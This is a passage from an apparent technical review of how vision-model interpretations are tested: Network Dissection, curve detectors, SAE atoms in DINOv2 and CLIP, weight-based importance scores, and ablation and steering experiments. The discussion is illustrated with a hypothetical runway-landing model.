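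Accentuation can also add things that were not in the original image. When Hamblin and colleagues accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, the image changed a lot, although the model had detected nothing like a bus in it. They therefore use an attribution map to hide changes in regions that did not contribute to the feature. They scale the map using many images, because scaling it to one image would make even a negligible contribution look bright. In the runway model, one could accentuate a supposed edge atom in a satellite crop. If the yellow cast deepened while the edges stayed the same, the label would be in doubt.

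### Network Dissection

All these methods leave a person to interpret the pictures. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tried to replace this judgement with a measurement. They assembled a dataset, Broden, in which people or existing programs had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit of a convolutional network, they:

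1. found the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the dataset;
2. enlarged its activation maps to the size of the images and kept the regions above that level;
3. compared these regions with the labelled mask for each concept.

The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both the unit's regions and the mask, divided by the number in either. Both numbers cover the whole dataset except images without labels of the relevant type. A unit counts as a detector if its best IoU exceeds 0.04.

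If a dataset has one million pixels, a unit keeps 5,000. Suppose runway markings cover 10,000 pixels, and 3,000 of the unit's pixels fall on them. The union is then 5,000 + 10,000 − 3,000 = 12,000 pixels, and the IoU is 3,000 / 12,000 = 0.25.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the 0.04 cut-off as surprisingly low. In the example, a unit would pass as a detector of runway markings with only 577 of its 5,000 pixels (about 12%) on them. But the cut-off can also be demanding. If tarmac covers 100,000 pixels, a unit whose 5,000 pixels all lie on tarmac scores only 0.05. The same IoU can therefore mean different things for small and large concepts. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off alters the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so the method is safer for comparing networks than for labelling a particular unit.

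To compare individual neurons with random directions, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotation preserves all the information, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This suggests that neurons are more interpretable than random directions, but it doesn't show that they are more interpretable than directions found by dictionary learning.

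People also judged whether the automatic labels fitted the image patches that activated each unit most strongly. For interpretable units in the last layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden had too few suitable concepts. A unit that responds to something outside Broden's list will score badly even if its pictures are clear, so the method gives up the main advantage of looking at them. In one case people labelled a unit "windows" and the program labelled it "chequered". Overlap with masks alone is not enough to tell whether that unit responds to the content or the texture.

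### The curve-detector study

The fullest older example of inspection combined with other evidence is the work on InceptionV1's curve detectors. Cammarata and colleagues studied ten neurons in one layer and made four claims: that curves themselves activate them, that they respond to many kinds of curve, that they have no other important function, and that together they cover all orientations. Olah and colleagues list seven lines of evidence:

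1. Activation maximisation produces curves. It did so even when the researchers rewarded it for variety.
2. Real images that strongly activate the neurons contain curves in the expected orientation.
3. Drawn curves activate the neurons, some of them up to 24 standard deviations above the average on real images. Straight lines and sharp corners have a much weaker effect.
4. When the researchers rotate an image, one neuron gradually stops firing and the next one starts.
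5. The weights that feed each neuron form a plausible method of detecting curves, with positive weights from simpler curve detectors arranged along the arc.
6. Neurons in the next layer use the curve detectors to detect shapes such as circles and spirals.
7. Replacement neurons with weights set by hand behave much like the originals.

Only the first two of the seven are inspection in the usual sense. The other five test the idea that inspection suggested, and could have refuted it. None of the seven removes the neurons and measures the effect on classification, so the evidence for what the neurons detect is much stronger than the evidence for how much the network's answers depend on them.

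Cammarata and colleagues expected to need a week to reach such confidence, but they spent months. They say that they understood the basics at first glance, which is encouraging for anyone who has to label 512 atoms. But a first glance can be wrong. One neuron in a later layer looked like a curve detector with odd secondary responses, until real images showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

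### What researchers do with vision transformers now

Both projects date from when researchers mainly studied individual neurons in convolutional networks. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to the same network and found that some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, still synthesise images, including for the intermediate layers of vision transformers. But many researchers now train SAEs and inspect their atoms.

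*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* does this on a large scale, with about 6,600 SAE features labelled by hand across the layers of three vision transformers. The paper also reports blind ratings of a random mixture of features and neurons, made by the research team and by 16 non-experts. Both groups found the features easier to interpret than the neurons in every layer. Random sampling avoids the selection problem that affected the runway atoms. However, the ratings measure whether people could see a pattern, not whether that pattern was correct. For curve detectors the paper goes further, showing that those in the second layer of one transformer each prefer a particular angle and together cover the full range.

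Labelling thousands of features by hand is slow. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) automate it in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, using a model that combines a vision encoder and a language model. They give the model an empty image, artificially activate one feature in the encoder, and prompt the language model to describe the image. As in activation maximisation, the description comes from the feature's effect and not from whatever accompanies the feature in a dataset. Combining this method with top-activating examples produced the best descriptions.

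*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) updates the idea behind Network Dissection by matching atoms to attributes that people have labelled. Several atoms can share one attribute, which counts as present if any of them is active. For the attribute "striped belly", this works if one atom responds to striped bellies on small birds and another to those on large birds. It works less well for the paper's own example, in which one atom responds to stripes and another to bellies, because a plain belly would also count as striped.

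A second test of the matches uses pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as whether the belly is plain or striped. The matched atoms should switch on when the attribute appears and off when it disappears. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to do worse on this test, so a close match with labelled images can overstate how well an atom tracks the attribute.

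## The case for measuring how heavily a head weights a feature

A feature can be labelled correctly even if the model doesn't use it to classify the image. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of grass in a photograph of a St Bernard. A dictionary may need a grass atom to describe the model's activity on that photograph, but the model may not need the grass to recognise the dog.

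The most direct way to measure how heavily a task head weights a feature is to look at the head's weights. If the head is linear, its output is a sum with one term for each atom, and anyone who has the weights can calculate every term. These terms show what each atom contributed while the model was working normally. Ablation can put a model into a state that no real image would produce, which makes it hard to know whether the output changed because the feature was missing or because the state was unusual.

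### The formula for a linear head

Fel and colleagues set out the calculation in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, their study of DINOv2. Let A be a matrix with one row for each token, and W a matrix with one row of weights for each output. Apart from a constant, the outputs of a linear head are

Y = A·Wᵀ

The dictionary approximates the tokens as A ≈ Z·D. Each row of Z lists the strengths of all the atoms in one token, and each row of D is the direction of one atom. Substituting gives

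Y ≈ (Z·D)·Wᵀ = Z·(D·Wᵀ)

The matrix D·Wᵀ has a row for each atom and a column for each output. Its entry for atom j and output k is d_j·w_k, the amount by which one unit of the atom changes that output. Multiplying this by the atom's average strength gives its importance:

importance_jk = E(z_j) × (d_j·w_k)

The importances of all the atoms sum to E(Z)·D·Wᵀ, the average output as far as the dictionary captures it. So they rank the atoms and also divide this average among them.

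In the two-neuron model from the first section, D·Wᵀ is 1 for runway edge, 0 for satellite palette and −1 for haze. If their average strengths are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, their importances are 0.5, 0 and −0.1, which add up to an average output of 0.4. The palette is the most active of the three features, but its importance is 0 because the head gives it no weight. The reliance score for the runway model is a variant of this formula that drops the signs and combines the four corners.

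The average should cover only the tokens that the head reads. DINOv2-B has four "register" tokens that don't correspond to any patch, and hundreds of atoms are active only on those tokens. If the average included them, such an atom could get a high score for a head that reads only patch tokens.

### What the optimality proof covers

Fel, Boutin and colleagues proved that no other score can do better than this one on three standard tests. All three remove an atom by setting its strength to zero. In the deletion test, the experimenter removes the atoms in order of importance and records the output after each step. If the score is good, the output falls quickly. The insertion test starts with no atoms and adds them back. The third test removes random sets of atoms and measures how well the change in output correlates with their importance.

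The proof applies to the penultimate layer of a classifier, where the score for a class is a linear function of the activity. Four common importance measures are optimal there, and all four amount to multiplying an atom's strength by its weight. To see why, suppose three atoms contribute 3, 1 and −2 to an output of 2. Removing an atom subtracts exactly its contribution, whichever others are missing. Removing them from largest contribution to smallest takes the output to −1, then −2, then 0, and no other order gives a lower value at any step.

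For a linear head, reading the weights gives the same answer as zero ablation, so there is no need to run the ablation. But the optimality result takes the dictionary as given and assumes that zero is the right stand-in for a missing feature. Deletion and insertion also test only the order of the scores, not their sizes. That order has to respect signs, because a score that ignored them would remove the −2 atom second and raise the output from −1 to 1. The proof therefore does not extend to the runway model's reliance score.

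The proof also concerns one image at a time. Averaging the contributions over a dataset gives the best single order for the whole dataset, but the best order for a particular image may be quite different. In their 2023 paper, Fel and colleagues used the scores for individual images to find details that an average over the class would have hidden. For the ImageNet class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. In some others, the most important concept was a pile of round, yellow objects, and the model classified only 40% of those images correctly. The scores also helped to explain mistakes. The model had called an orange a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof a lemon because of its wedge shape.

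The guarantee doesn't hold without linearity, because the effect of removing one atom then depends on which others are present. The 2023 paper also compared eight importance measures at successive blocks of ResNet50, a convolutional network. The measures were generally more faithful at later blocks, where fewer layers separated the atoms from the output.

### What the average leaves out

Even with a linear head, average contribution shares a weakness of the runway reliance score, because an atom can score highly just by being active all the time. Suppose one atom has strength 1 on every image and a weight of 2 for "lemon", so its importance is 2. Another atom has the same weight but is active on only 1% of images, at strength 10, so its importance is 0.2. The constant atom adds 2 to the lemon score of every image, which cannot help the model distinguish lemons from anything else, while the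 rare atom adds 20 to the score of a few images and probably determines how they are classified.

Multiplying the weight by the standard deviation of the atom's strength, instead of its average, would give the constant atom a score of 0 and the rare one about 2. The Sobol index, a variance-based score in the 2023 paper, would not solve this problem. Its variance comes from turning atoms down at random within an image, not from differences between images, so the constant atom would still score highly.

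Contributions with opposite signs can also cancel in the average. In a K-SVD dictionary like the runway model's, a single atom may raise an output on one image and lower it on the next. This can't happen in the DINOv2 dictionary, where strengths are never negative, but contributions from different atoms can still cancel when added together. Fel and colleagues found atoms in DINOv2 that point in almost opposite directions, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. If the two contribute 0.4 and −0.4 on average, adding them to measure how much a head relies on shirt colour gives zero.

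As in the runway model, the head also reads whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. If R is that remainder, the exact expression is

Y = Z·D·Wᵀ + R·Wᵀ

In the DINOv2 dictionary, R holds nearly 12% of the variation in the tokens, but it could account for a much larger or smaller share of the output. Training an SAE favours directions in which the tokens vary a lot, whether or not any head reads them. Suppose the tokens have a variance of 99 along one direction and 1 along another. A dictionary that captures only the first direction reproduces 99% of the variation, but is useless for explaining a head that reads only the second. R·Wᵀ is as easy to calculate as any atom's contribution, so it should be reported alongside them.

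### What three DINOv2 heads draw on

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues applied the formula to three linear heads on the same frozen DINOv2-B. One classified ImageNet photographs, one did segmentation (labelling each part of an image by the kind of object it belongs to), and one estimated depth. The classification head used the largest share of the 32,000 atoms and the depth head the smallest. The researchers suggest that the classification head probably uses so many because it has 1,000 outputs. The difference therefore doesn't have to mean that naming objects takes more visual knowledge than judging distance.

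They also found that the 100 most important atoms for each task point in more similar directions than randomly chosen atoms, and they take this as a sign that each task uses its own small region of the activation space. But the similarity follows partly from how they chose the atoms. An atom scores highly partly because it lines up with the head's weights, and atoms that line up with the same few weight vectors will tend to point in similar directions. A fairer baseline would be the top atoms for random heads with the same number of outputs.

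All of the top 50 atoms for segmentation follow the outlines of objects, such as animals' ears, the edges of towers and the spines of sea urchins. Outlines make sense for segmentation because the task depends on where objects end, and the formula was not designed to look for them. The top atoms for classification include some that respond to objects and their parts, along with some odder "Elsewhere" atoms that are active everywhere except on the object.

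The depth atoms were harder to name from pictures alone, so the researchers altered the images and recorded how the activity of the top 100 changed. They used five alterations:

- a local median filter, to suppress shadows;
- a blur over the whole image, to remove fine detail;
- a high-pass filter, to emphasise lines and geometric patterns;
- a soft edge enhancement, to keep the contours;
- a geometric warp, to distort perspective.

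The atoms formed three clusters. Atoms in the first reacted to the warp and the high-pass filter, and their pictures showed converging lines. Atoms in the second reacted mainly to the median filter and seemed to respond to shadows and gradual changes in lighting. Atoms in the third reacted to the blur and the median filter, and responded to places where fine texture gives way to smooth areas. People use perspective, shading and texture to judge depth with one eye. Lighting is therefore content for a depth head, although it counts as style for the runway model.

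This is good evidence that the depth head draws on several kinds of cue, but the boundaries between them are uncertain. Many atoms reacted to more than one kind of alteration. A median filter removes fine texture as well as shadows, so it can't separate those two cues by itself. The test also measured the atoms' activity, not the depth map. Because the head is linear, multiplying each atom's change in activity by its weight would show how far each alteration moves the estimated depth through that atom. Repeating the test on 100 atoms that the head ignores would show whether the three clusters are specific to depth.

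### Direct contributions in CLIP

The formula covers only the step from the last layer to the output. Researchers had already begun to apply the same idea to components deeper inside a model, starting with CLIP. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its final representation with a vector for each class name, so the class vectors serve as the head's weights.

In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues used the fact that a token is a running sum. CLIP's image representation is a matrix P times the final class token, so it splits into the same terms. The part that comes from token i through one attention head is

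c_i = α_i · P·M·z_i

where z_i is the token, α_i is the attention weight that the class token gives it, and M is the head's value-output matrix, which determines what the head copies from a token and in what form. Adding up these terms for all tokens, heads and layers, together with the MLP terms and the starting value, gives the whole representation. Each term is called a direct contribution, because it goes straight into the final sum without passing through a later layer.

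The sum is exact only for the image the model has just processed. The attention weights depend on the image, and so does layer normalisation, which rescales each token by the spread of its values. Gandelsman and colleagues recorded the scale during the run and treated it as a constant. If a component were actually missing, the scale and the later attention weights would change too.

To find out which terms matter, they mean-ablated direct contributions and left the rest of the model's computation unchanged. The MLPs' direct contributions mattered little in all three sizes of CLIP they tested. Mean-ablating all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference, but ablating those four as well drastically reduced accuracy. The early layers still affect the output through later layers, but their direct contributions don't include this effect.

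Gandelsman and colleagues chose phrases for each attention head based on how its output varies, not on its average, so a constant contribution could not dominate the search. From a pool of 3,498 descriptions, the search picks the one along which the head's output varies most across images, subtracts that part, and repeats. As a check, they kept only the part of each late head's output that 60 such phrases could express and replaced everything else with averages. Accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. This small drop is limited evidence for the phrases, because the output of an attention head in this model has only 64 independent directions, and 60 phrases cover nearly all of them. With as few as ten phrases per head, the descriptions did better than common words or random vectors, which is stronger evidence.

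A second check used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Models often mistake a waterbird on land for a landbird because they rely on the background. Gandelsman and colleagues picked out the heads whose phrases described locations and replaced their direct contributions with averages. In the same CLIP model, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten randomly chosen heads gave 57.7% at best in five trials. The labels were therefore good enough to find heads that carry information about the background. However, the gain was only about six points in the largest model, and many heads had no clear role.

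### Following a neuron through later attention heads

Direct contributions say almost nothing about the neurons in the MLPs. A neuron usually acts on patch tokens, while CLIP's output comes from the class token, so most of its influence has to travel through attention. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, calculated this part of the influence. If a neuron has activation p_i on token i, it adds p_i·w to that token, where w is a fixed vector of weights. A later attention head then carries some of this to the class token. Adding up all the later heads and all the tokens gives the neuron's second-order effect:

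effect = Σ_h Σ_i (p_i · α_ih) · (P·M_h·w)

The first bracket depends on the image, and is large if the neuron is active on a patch that head h attends to. The second bracket contains only weights, and gives the direction in which the neuron changes the output through that head.

In a small CLIP model with twelve layers, these effects mattered most in layers 8 to 10. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, so an average contribution would make nearly all of these neurons look negligible. A single direction described each neuron's effect with almost no loss of accuracy, which made it possible to look for words that match the direction. One neuron pushed the output towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the images on which it had the largest effect included boats and cars.

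The researchers also compared the calculation with ordinary ablation. Accuracy was 52.3% when they replaced the activations of all the neurons in layer 9 with their averages and let the later layers respond. It was 29.6% when they replaced only the second-order effects in the final sum. Removing part of the neurons' influence therefore did more damage than removing all of it. The researchers attribute this to self-repair, in which later components make up for what is missing. If they are right, ablation underestimates what the neurons normally do, which is one of the best arguments for reading contributions from an undisturbed run.

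However, the 29.6% is not a reliable measure of the neurons' true importance. The experiment removes one part of the neurons' influence from the final sum, while everything else still reflects their presence, and this mismatch may cause some of the damage. The 29.6% also measures how much information takes a particular route, whereas the other figure measures how well the model would manage without the neurons.

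The calculation omits two other ways a neuron can affect the output. It can change the attention patterns of later heads, and it can change the activity of later neurons. Finding no second-order effect for a "runway edge" neuron would therefore not rule out that the model uses it, since the neuron might direct later heads' attention to the runway.

### Beyond CLIP

Both of these methods use CLIP's text encoder to name directions, and DINOv2 doesn't have one. Some other vision transformers merge patches or restrict attention to small windows, so the sum has to be worked out again for each design. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) dealt with both problems in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*. Their program works backwards from the model's output, splitting each linear operation into a sum and stopping at nonlinear ones. They then trained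 a linear map for each component so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's representation of the same image. A penalty keeps each map close to a rotation, because a map that stretched some directions more than others could make a minor feature of a component look like its main one.

They tested the maps on DeiT, a vision transformer with an ImageNet classification head. The head's own class vectors can label the components without CLIP, so those labels served as a comparison. On average, 18.5% of the ten labels per component matched exactly after mapping to CLIP, compared with 8% when all components shared a single map. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give about 1%, so the maps preserve real information, but more than four in five labels changed. Some of the changes were small, since a different label can be nearly right. Even so, it would be unwise to trust one specific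 phrase attached to one component of DINOv2.

Broad properties such as colour, shape and location are safer. Balasubramanian and colleagues ranked components by their scores for each property, then compared those rankings with how well each component's output tracked CLIP's scores for the images. The rank correlations were between 0.53 and 0.85. Both rankings use the same trained maps and would share any error in them, so this evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest. The Waterbirds test is more independent. Removing ten components associated with location improved worst-group accuracy in all six models tested, for example from 80.0% to 91.1% in DINO. DINOv2 started at 96.7% and had little room to improve.

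They also found that many components often carry the same property, especially in models trained on ImageNet. In two of the larger models, no single component responded strongly to any of the properties, although groups of components did. A model can therefore rely heavily on a property even if each component scores low for it.

### Reading an attention head without images

All the methods above combine weights with activity, so their results depend on the images that the researchers choose. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, tried to do without activity. They applied singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into simple parts, to the value-output matrix of each attention head in CLIP:

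M = σ₁·u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂·u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃·u₃v₃ᵀ + …

In their notation, each u is a direction that the head reads from a token, v is the direction that it writes in response, and the singular value σ measures how strongly the head converts one into the other. A large CLIP model has 64 such pairs per head. The researchers described each v as a combination of a few concepts from a list of 1.35 million, using a rule that favours concepts related to each other. Their concepts for the strongest direction in one head included "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". The earlier method could only describe the whole head as related to colour.

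They checked the descriptions in several ways. A language model rated how well the concepts for each direction fit together, though the rule for choosing the concepts already favours a good rating. In a stricter test, they replaced the directions in the last layer with versions rebuilt from the concepts, and classification accuracy hardly changed. They also retrieved the images that best matched each direction, and a vision-language model generally rated the images as fitting the description.

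On Waterbirds, Gentile and colleagues set the singular values of background-related directions to zero. This raised accuracy on the worst group from 47.9% to 70.6%, while doing the same to random directions lowered it to 45.1%. Removing whole heads, as in the 2023 work, gave 68.0% when they replaced the heads with zeros to keep the comparison data-free. The original experiment replaced the heads with averages and reached 72.9%. The choice of replacement made more difference here than the choice between removing whole heads and removing single directions.

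The method still depends partly on images, because the researchers subtract an average computed over a large image collection to compare directions with text. The descriptions also fit less well in earlier layers, partly because the matrix P, which turns a token into CLIP's output, was trained for the last layer.

A more basic difficulty is that a singular value measures what an attention head can do, and not what it does. The contribution of one direction to the class token is

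σ · v · Σ_i α_i (u·z_i)

so it is zero if no token that receives attention contains anything along u. An attention head in the runway model could have a large singular value for haze, left over from DINOv2's training on general photographs. On a dataset with nothing but clear skies, that direction might never contribute to the position of a single corner.

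## The case for removing or editing the component

Calculations from weights miss some of the routes by which a component deep inside a model affects the output. Removing the component and running the rest of the model avoids this problem, because the change in the output includes the effects of every route, even those nobody has thought of.

Removing a component can also show whether it causes an error or only accompanies it. Suppose the landing model places the corners too high on images where its haze atom is active. The atom may be shifting them, or the hazy images may also be the distant ones, and distance may be causing the error instead. Collecting more images of the same kind won't separate these explanations, but subtracting the atom from the tokens and running the head again will. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation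 of Vision Models*, compare this with genetics, where biologists learned what genes do by knocking them out and observing the organism. A synthetic image or a correlation with a human concept gives a hypothesis about the model, and in their view only an intervention tests it.

### The dispute over single units

One of the first large tests of this kind had an awkward result for researchers who study units through pictures. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether a network depends most on the units that respond to a single class. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

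selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activity on its favourite class and μ_rest its average on all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on waterfalls and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8.

They then fixed one unit at a time at zero (using its average instead did more damage) and measured how much worse the network did on test images. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the selective units mattered less than the others. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective units were also no more important than the others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that interpreting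 networks through highly selective units, or synthesising images for them, may be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied by measuring accuracy on each class separately. One unit in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place responds to beds. When they removed it, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. With 365 classes, even a loss of that size lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points (50/365). Class selectivity again predicted overall damage poorly, but it predicted the damage to the worst-hit class quite well.

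Looking only at the worst-hit class can exaggerate a unit's importance, though. Any disturbance will push some borderline images into the wrong class, and the largest of 365 accuracy losses can look serious even if the losses fall at random. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by rotating the layer's activity, as in Network Dissection, and removing random directions instead of units. The worst losses were smaller, even though a random direction has just as many chances to affect some class badly.

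They also tested whether the concepts a unit responds to predict which class is harmed most by removing it. They trained a simple classifier on the overlap between each unit's activity and labelled concepts, then applied it to networks not used in training. It correctly predicted the most harmed class for 39% of the units. This may be the most useful figure in the dispute, because it connects what a unit responds to with the effect of removing it.

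Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected that removing single units could not settle the matter, because other units may carry the same property. Nor can ablation show whether a network needed to develop selective units in the first place. They therefore added selectivity to the training objective:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α discourages selective units. In a CIFAR-10 network, it reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about two percentage points. In a network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering selectivity raised accuracy by more than two points.

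So networks can be trained to work without class-selective units, but an aviation authority can't infer from this how the network it is assessing works. If that network uses a bed detector to recognise bedrooms, the detector matters, even if another network could recognise them without one.

### Twenty units for a ski resort

Removing units in groups partly solves the problem of duplicates. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did this in VGG-16, another convolutional network trained on 365 kinds of place. They set each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer to zero in turn and measured how well the network could still tell one class from all the others, where guessing gives 50%. For ski resorts, the four units that mattered most respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed units together:

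| Units removed | Ski resorts against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing only the four most important units lowered ski-resort accuracy to 64.0%. The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the drop in accuracy on held-out ones, so they did not pick units that happened to matter for the test images. The pattern held for the other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class left an average accuracy of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points.

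The comparison between the two groups makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is, because the 492 units were those with the least effect on the class. Removing random groups of 20 units would be a fairer control. Zhou and colleagues had run a similar control in AlexNet, where removing the ten most informative units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points, while removing random units made almost no difference.

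Bau and colleagues also found that the units with the clearest meanings tended to be important to many classes, which helps to explain the original result. For example, a tree detector helps to recognise ski resorts, forests and parks, so it has a clear meaning but low class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues had warned that they measured selectivity for classes, not features.

The same study edited a network that generates images, where the effect of an edit is visible. Switching off 20 tree units in a generator of outdoor church scenes removed more than half of the tree pixels, and the generator filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door units could turn a window into a door but couldn't add a door to the sky. An edit that fails in one place is therefore weak evidence that a unit has no function.

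### Changing one atom and keeping the rest

Removing a whole neuron is a crude edit if the neuron responds to several features. With a dictionary, an experimenter can change one atom and leave the others alone. The procedure of Stevens and colleagues works like this:

1. Run the SAE on a token z to get the strength x_j of each atom and the rebuilt token ẑ.
2. Record the reconstruction error, e = z − ẑ.
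3. Change the strength of one atom from x_j to x_j′.
4. Rebuild the token with the new strength and add e back.
5. Run the rest of the model and compare the outputs.

Everything that stays the same cancels, which leaves

z′ = z + (x_j′ − x_j)·d_j

The patch from the two-neuron model has the edge feature at strength 2 and the palette feature at strength 1. The dictionary rebuilds its token as (1.5, 0.87). If the real token is (1.6, 0.9), the error is (0.1, 0.03). The task head multiplies the real token's two neuron values by 1 and 0.58 and adds the results, which gives an output of 2.12.

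Setting the palette to zero turns the token into (2.1, 0.03). The output stays at 2.12, as it should, because this head gives the palette no weight. If the error were left out, the edited token would be (2, 0) and the output 2.00, and the experimenter would blame the palette for a drop of 0.12 that came entirely from the dictionary's imperfect fit. With the error kept, halving the edge's strength lowers the output to 1.12, and removing the edge lowers it to 0.12.

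Adding the error back also has a drawback. If the dictionary has captured only part of the palette, the rest is in the error term e and survives the edit. The experimenter may then find no effect because some of the feature is still there.

### Blue jays, sand and vans

Stevens and colleagues applied the procedure to the eleventh of twelve layers in CLIP and DINOv2, with 24,576 atoms for each model. On top of CLIP they trained a linear head to recognise 200 species of bird. In one photograph of a blue jay, the top-activating examples for the most active atom on the wing showed blue feathers. When they turned this atom down, the head's prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a "yellow feathers" atom changed the prediction for another photograph from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird. Suppressing an atom for black chest markings changed it from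 Canada warbler, which has a black necklace, to Wilson's warbler, which has none.

These results are more informative than a fall in accuracy because the label predicts both that the answer should change and roughly what the new answer should be.

The DINOv2 experiments used a linear head that assigns each patch to a kind of object or surface. Suppressing a "sand" atom on every patch of an image, including those without sand, made the head relabel the sandy patches as "earth, ground" and "water" and left the others nearly unchanged. Suppressing a "car" atom in a street scene removed the cars from the output and also a van, so "vehicle" might be a better label. Top-activating examples would not have revealed this if they happened to show only cars.

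This evidence is limited to individual images, which the researchers found with an interactive tool. They acknowledge that finding atoms suitable for editing still takes manual exploration. The examples don't show how often suppressing the blue-feather atom leaves a blue jay's label unchanged, or how suppressing another, equally active atom would affect the label.

### How many atoms can steer CLIP

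In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) set one atom to a high strength on every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities shifted across a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their steerability score is based on the squared changes in probability. An atom that moves all the probability to one word scores about 1, and one that spreads it evenly over ten words scores about 0.1 (10 × 0.1²).

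Of 12,000 atoms sampled from layer 11, 1,322 (11%) scored above 0.1. About 100 of these moved nearly all the probability to one concept, such as "dragon". Steering a quarter of the atoms gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 50 for a quarter of the neurons. Much of this advantage comes from the size of the dictionary, which has 64 atoms for every neuron, since similar proportions of atoms and neurons can be steered.

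The other 89% of atoms may still have a function. Joseph and colleagues suggest that some may work only in combination with others, or may represent something the vocabulary has no word for. One atom promoted "sand", "desert" and "beach" without converging on any one of them. A high score also doesn't prove that CLIP normally uses an atom, because the researchers raised the atoms to a strength of 150, where the effect stopped growing, and real images may never activate them so strongly. Suppressing an atom on ordinary images would test whether CLIP relies on it.

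They ran that test on sets of atoms, using tasks where CLIP relies on the wrong property. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, hair colour interferes with classifying gender. The researchers selected atoms that were more active on blond people than on others, tuned the cut-off on validation images, and set the selected atoms to zero. They did the same for backgrounds in Waterbirds. In a strict version, the cut-off had to suit overall accuracy as well as accuracy on the worst group, while a relaxed version let other groups lose up to 4%. The table gives the best worst-group accuracy in any layer:

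| Dataset | Before | Selected atoms, strict | Selected atoms, relaxed | Selected neurons, relaxed | Random atoms, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.8% | 81.1% | 86.7% | 80.6% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds | 22.4% | 24.6% | 36.6% | 22.4% | 22.6% |

Random atoms had almost no effect, so the selection clearly found something relevant. But the strict gains are small. The worst-group accuracies for CelebA are all multiples of 1/180, which suggests that the group has 180 images. If so, the rise from 77.8% to 81.1% means six more images were classified correctly. Taking the best result from twelve layers and several SAEs also favours lucky results. The strict gain on Waterbirds is far below the 25 points that Gandelsman and colleagues gained by replacing the contributions of whole attention heads, although they used a different CLIP model.

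Ablation gave a clearer result for misleading text. CLIP may classify a photograph as a tiger because someone has written "tiger" on it. To find the atoms responsible, Joseph and colleagues added such text to ordinary images and selected the atoms whose activity rose, along with atoms that had similar directions, for a total of 495 out of 49,152. Suppressing them raised accuracy on three benchmarks of objects with misleading written labels from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell by only 0.7 points. This is good evidence that the group represents written text, but it doesn't validate that interpretation for any individual atom.

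### What a selective effect requires

A drop in performance is weak evidence for a label by itself, since almost any damage makes a model worse. If an atom in the landing model is labelled "left runway edge" and the label is right, turning the atom down should move the two left corners and have little effect on the right ones. The left corners should move further as the atom gets weaker, and turning down equally active atoms with other labels should move them less.

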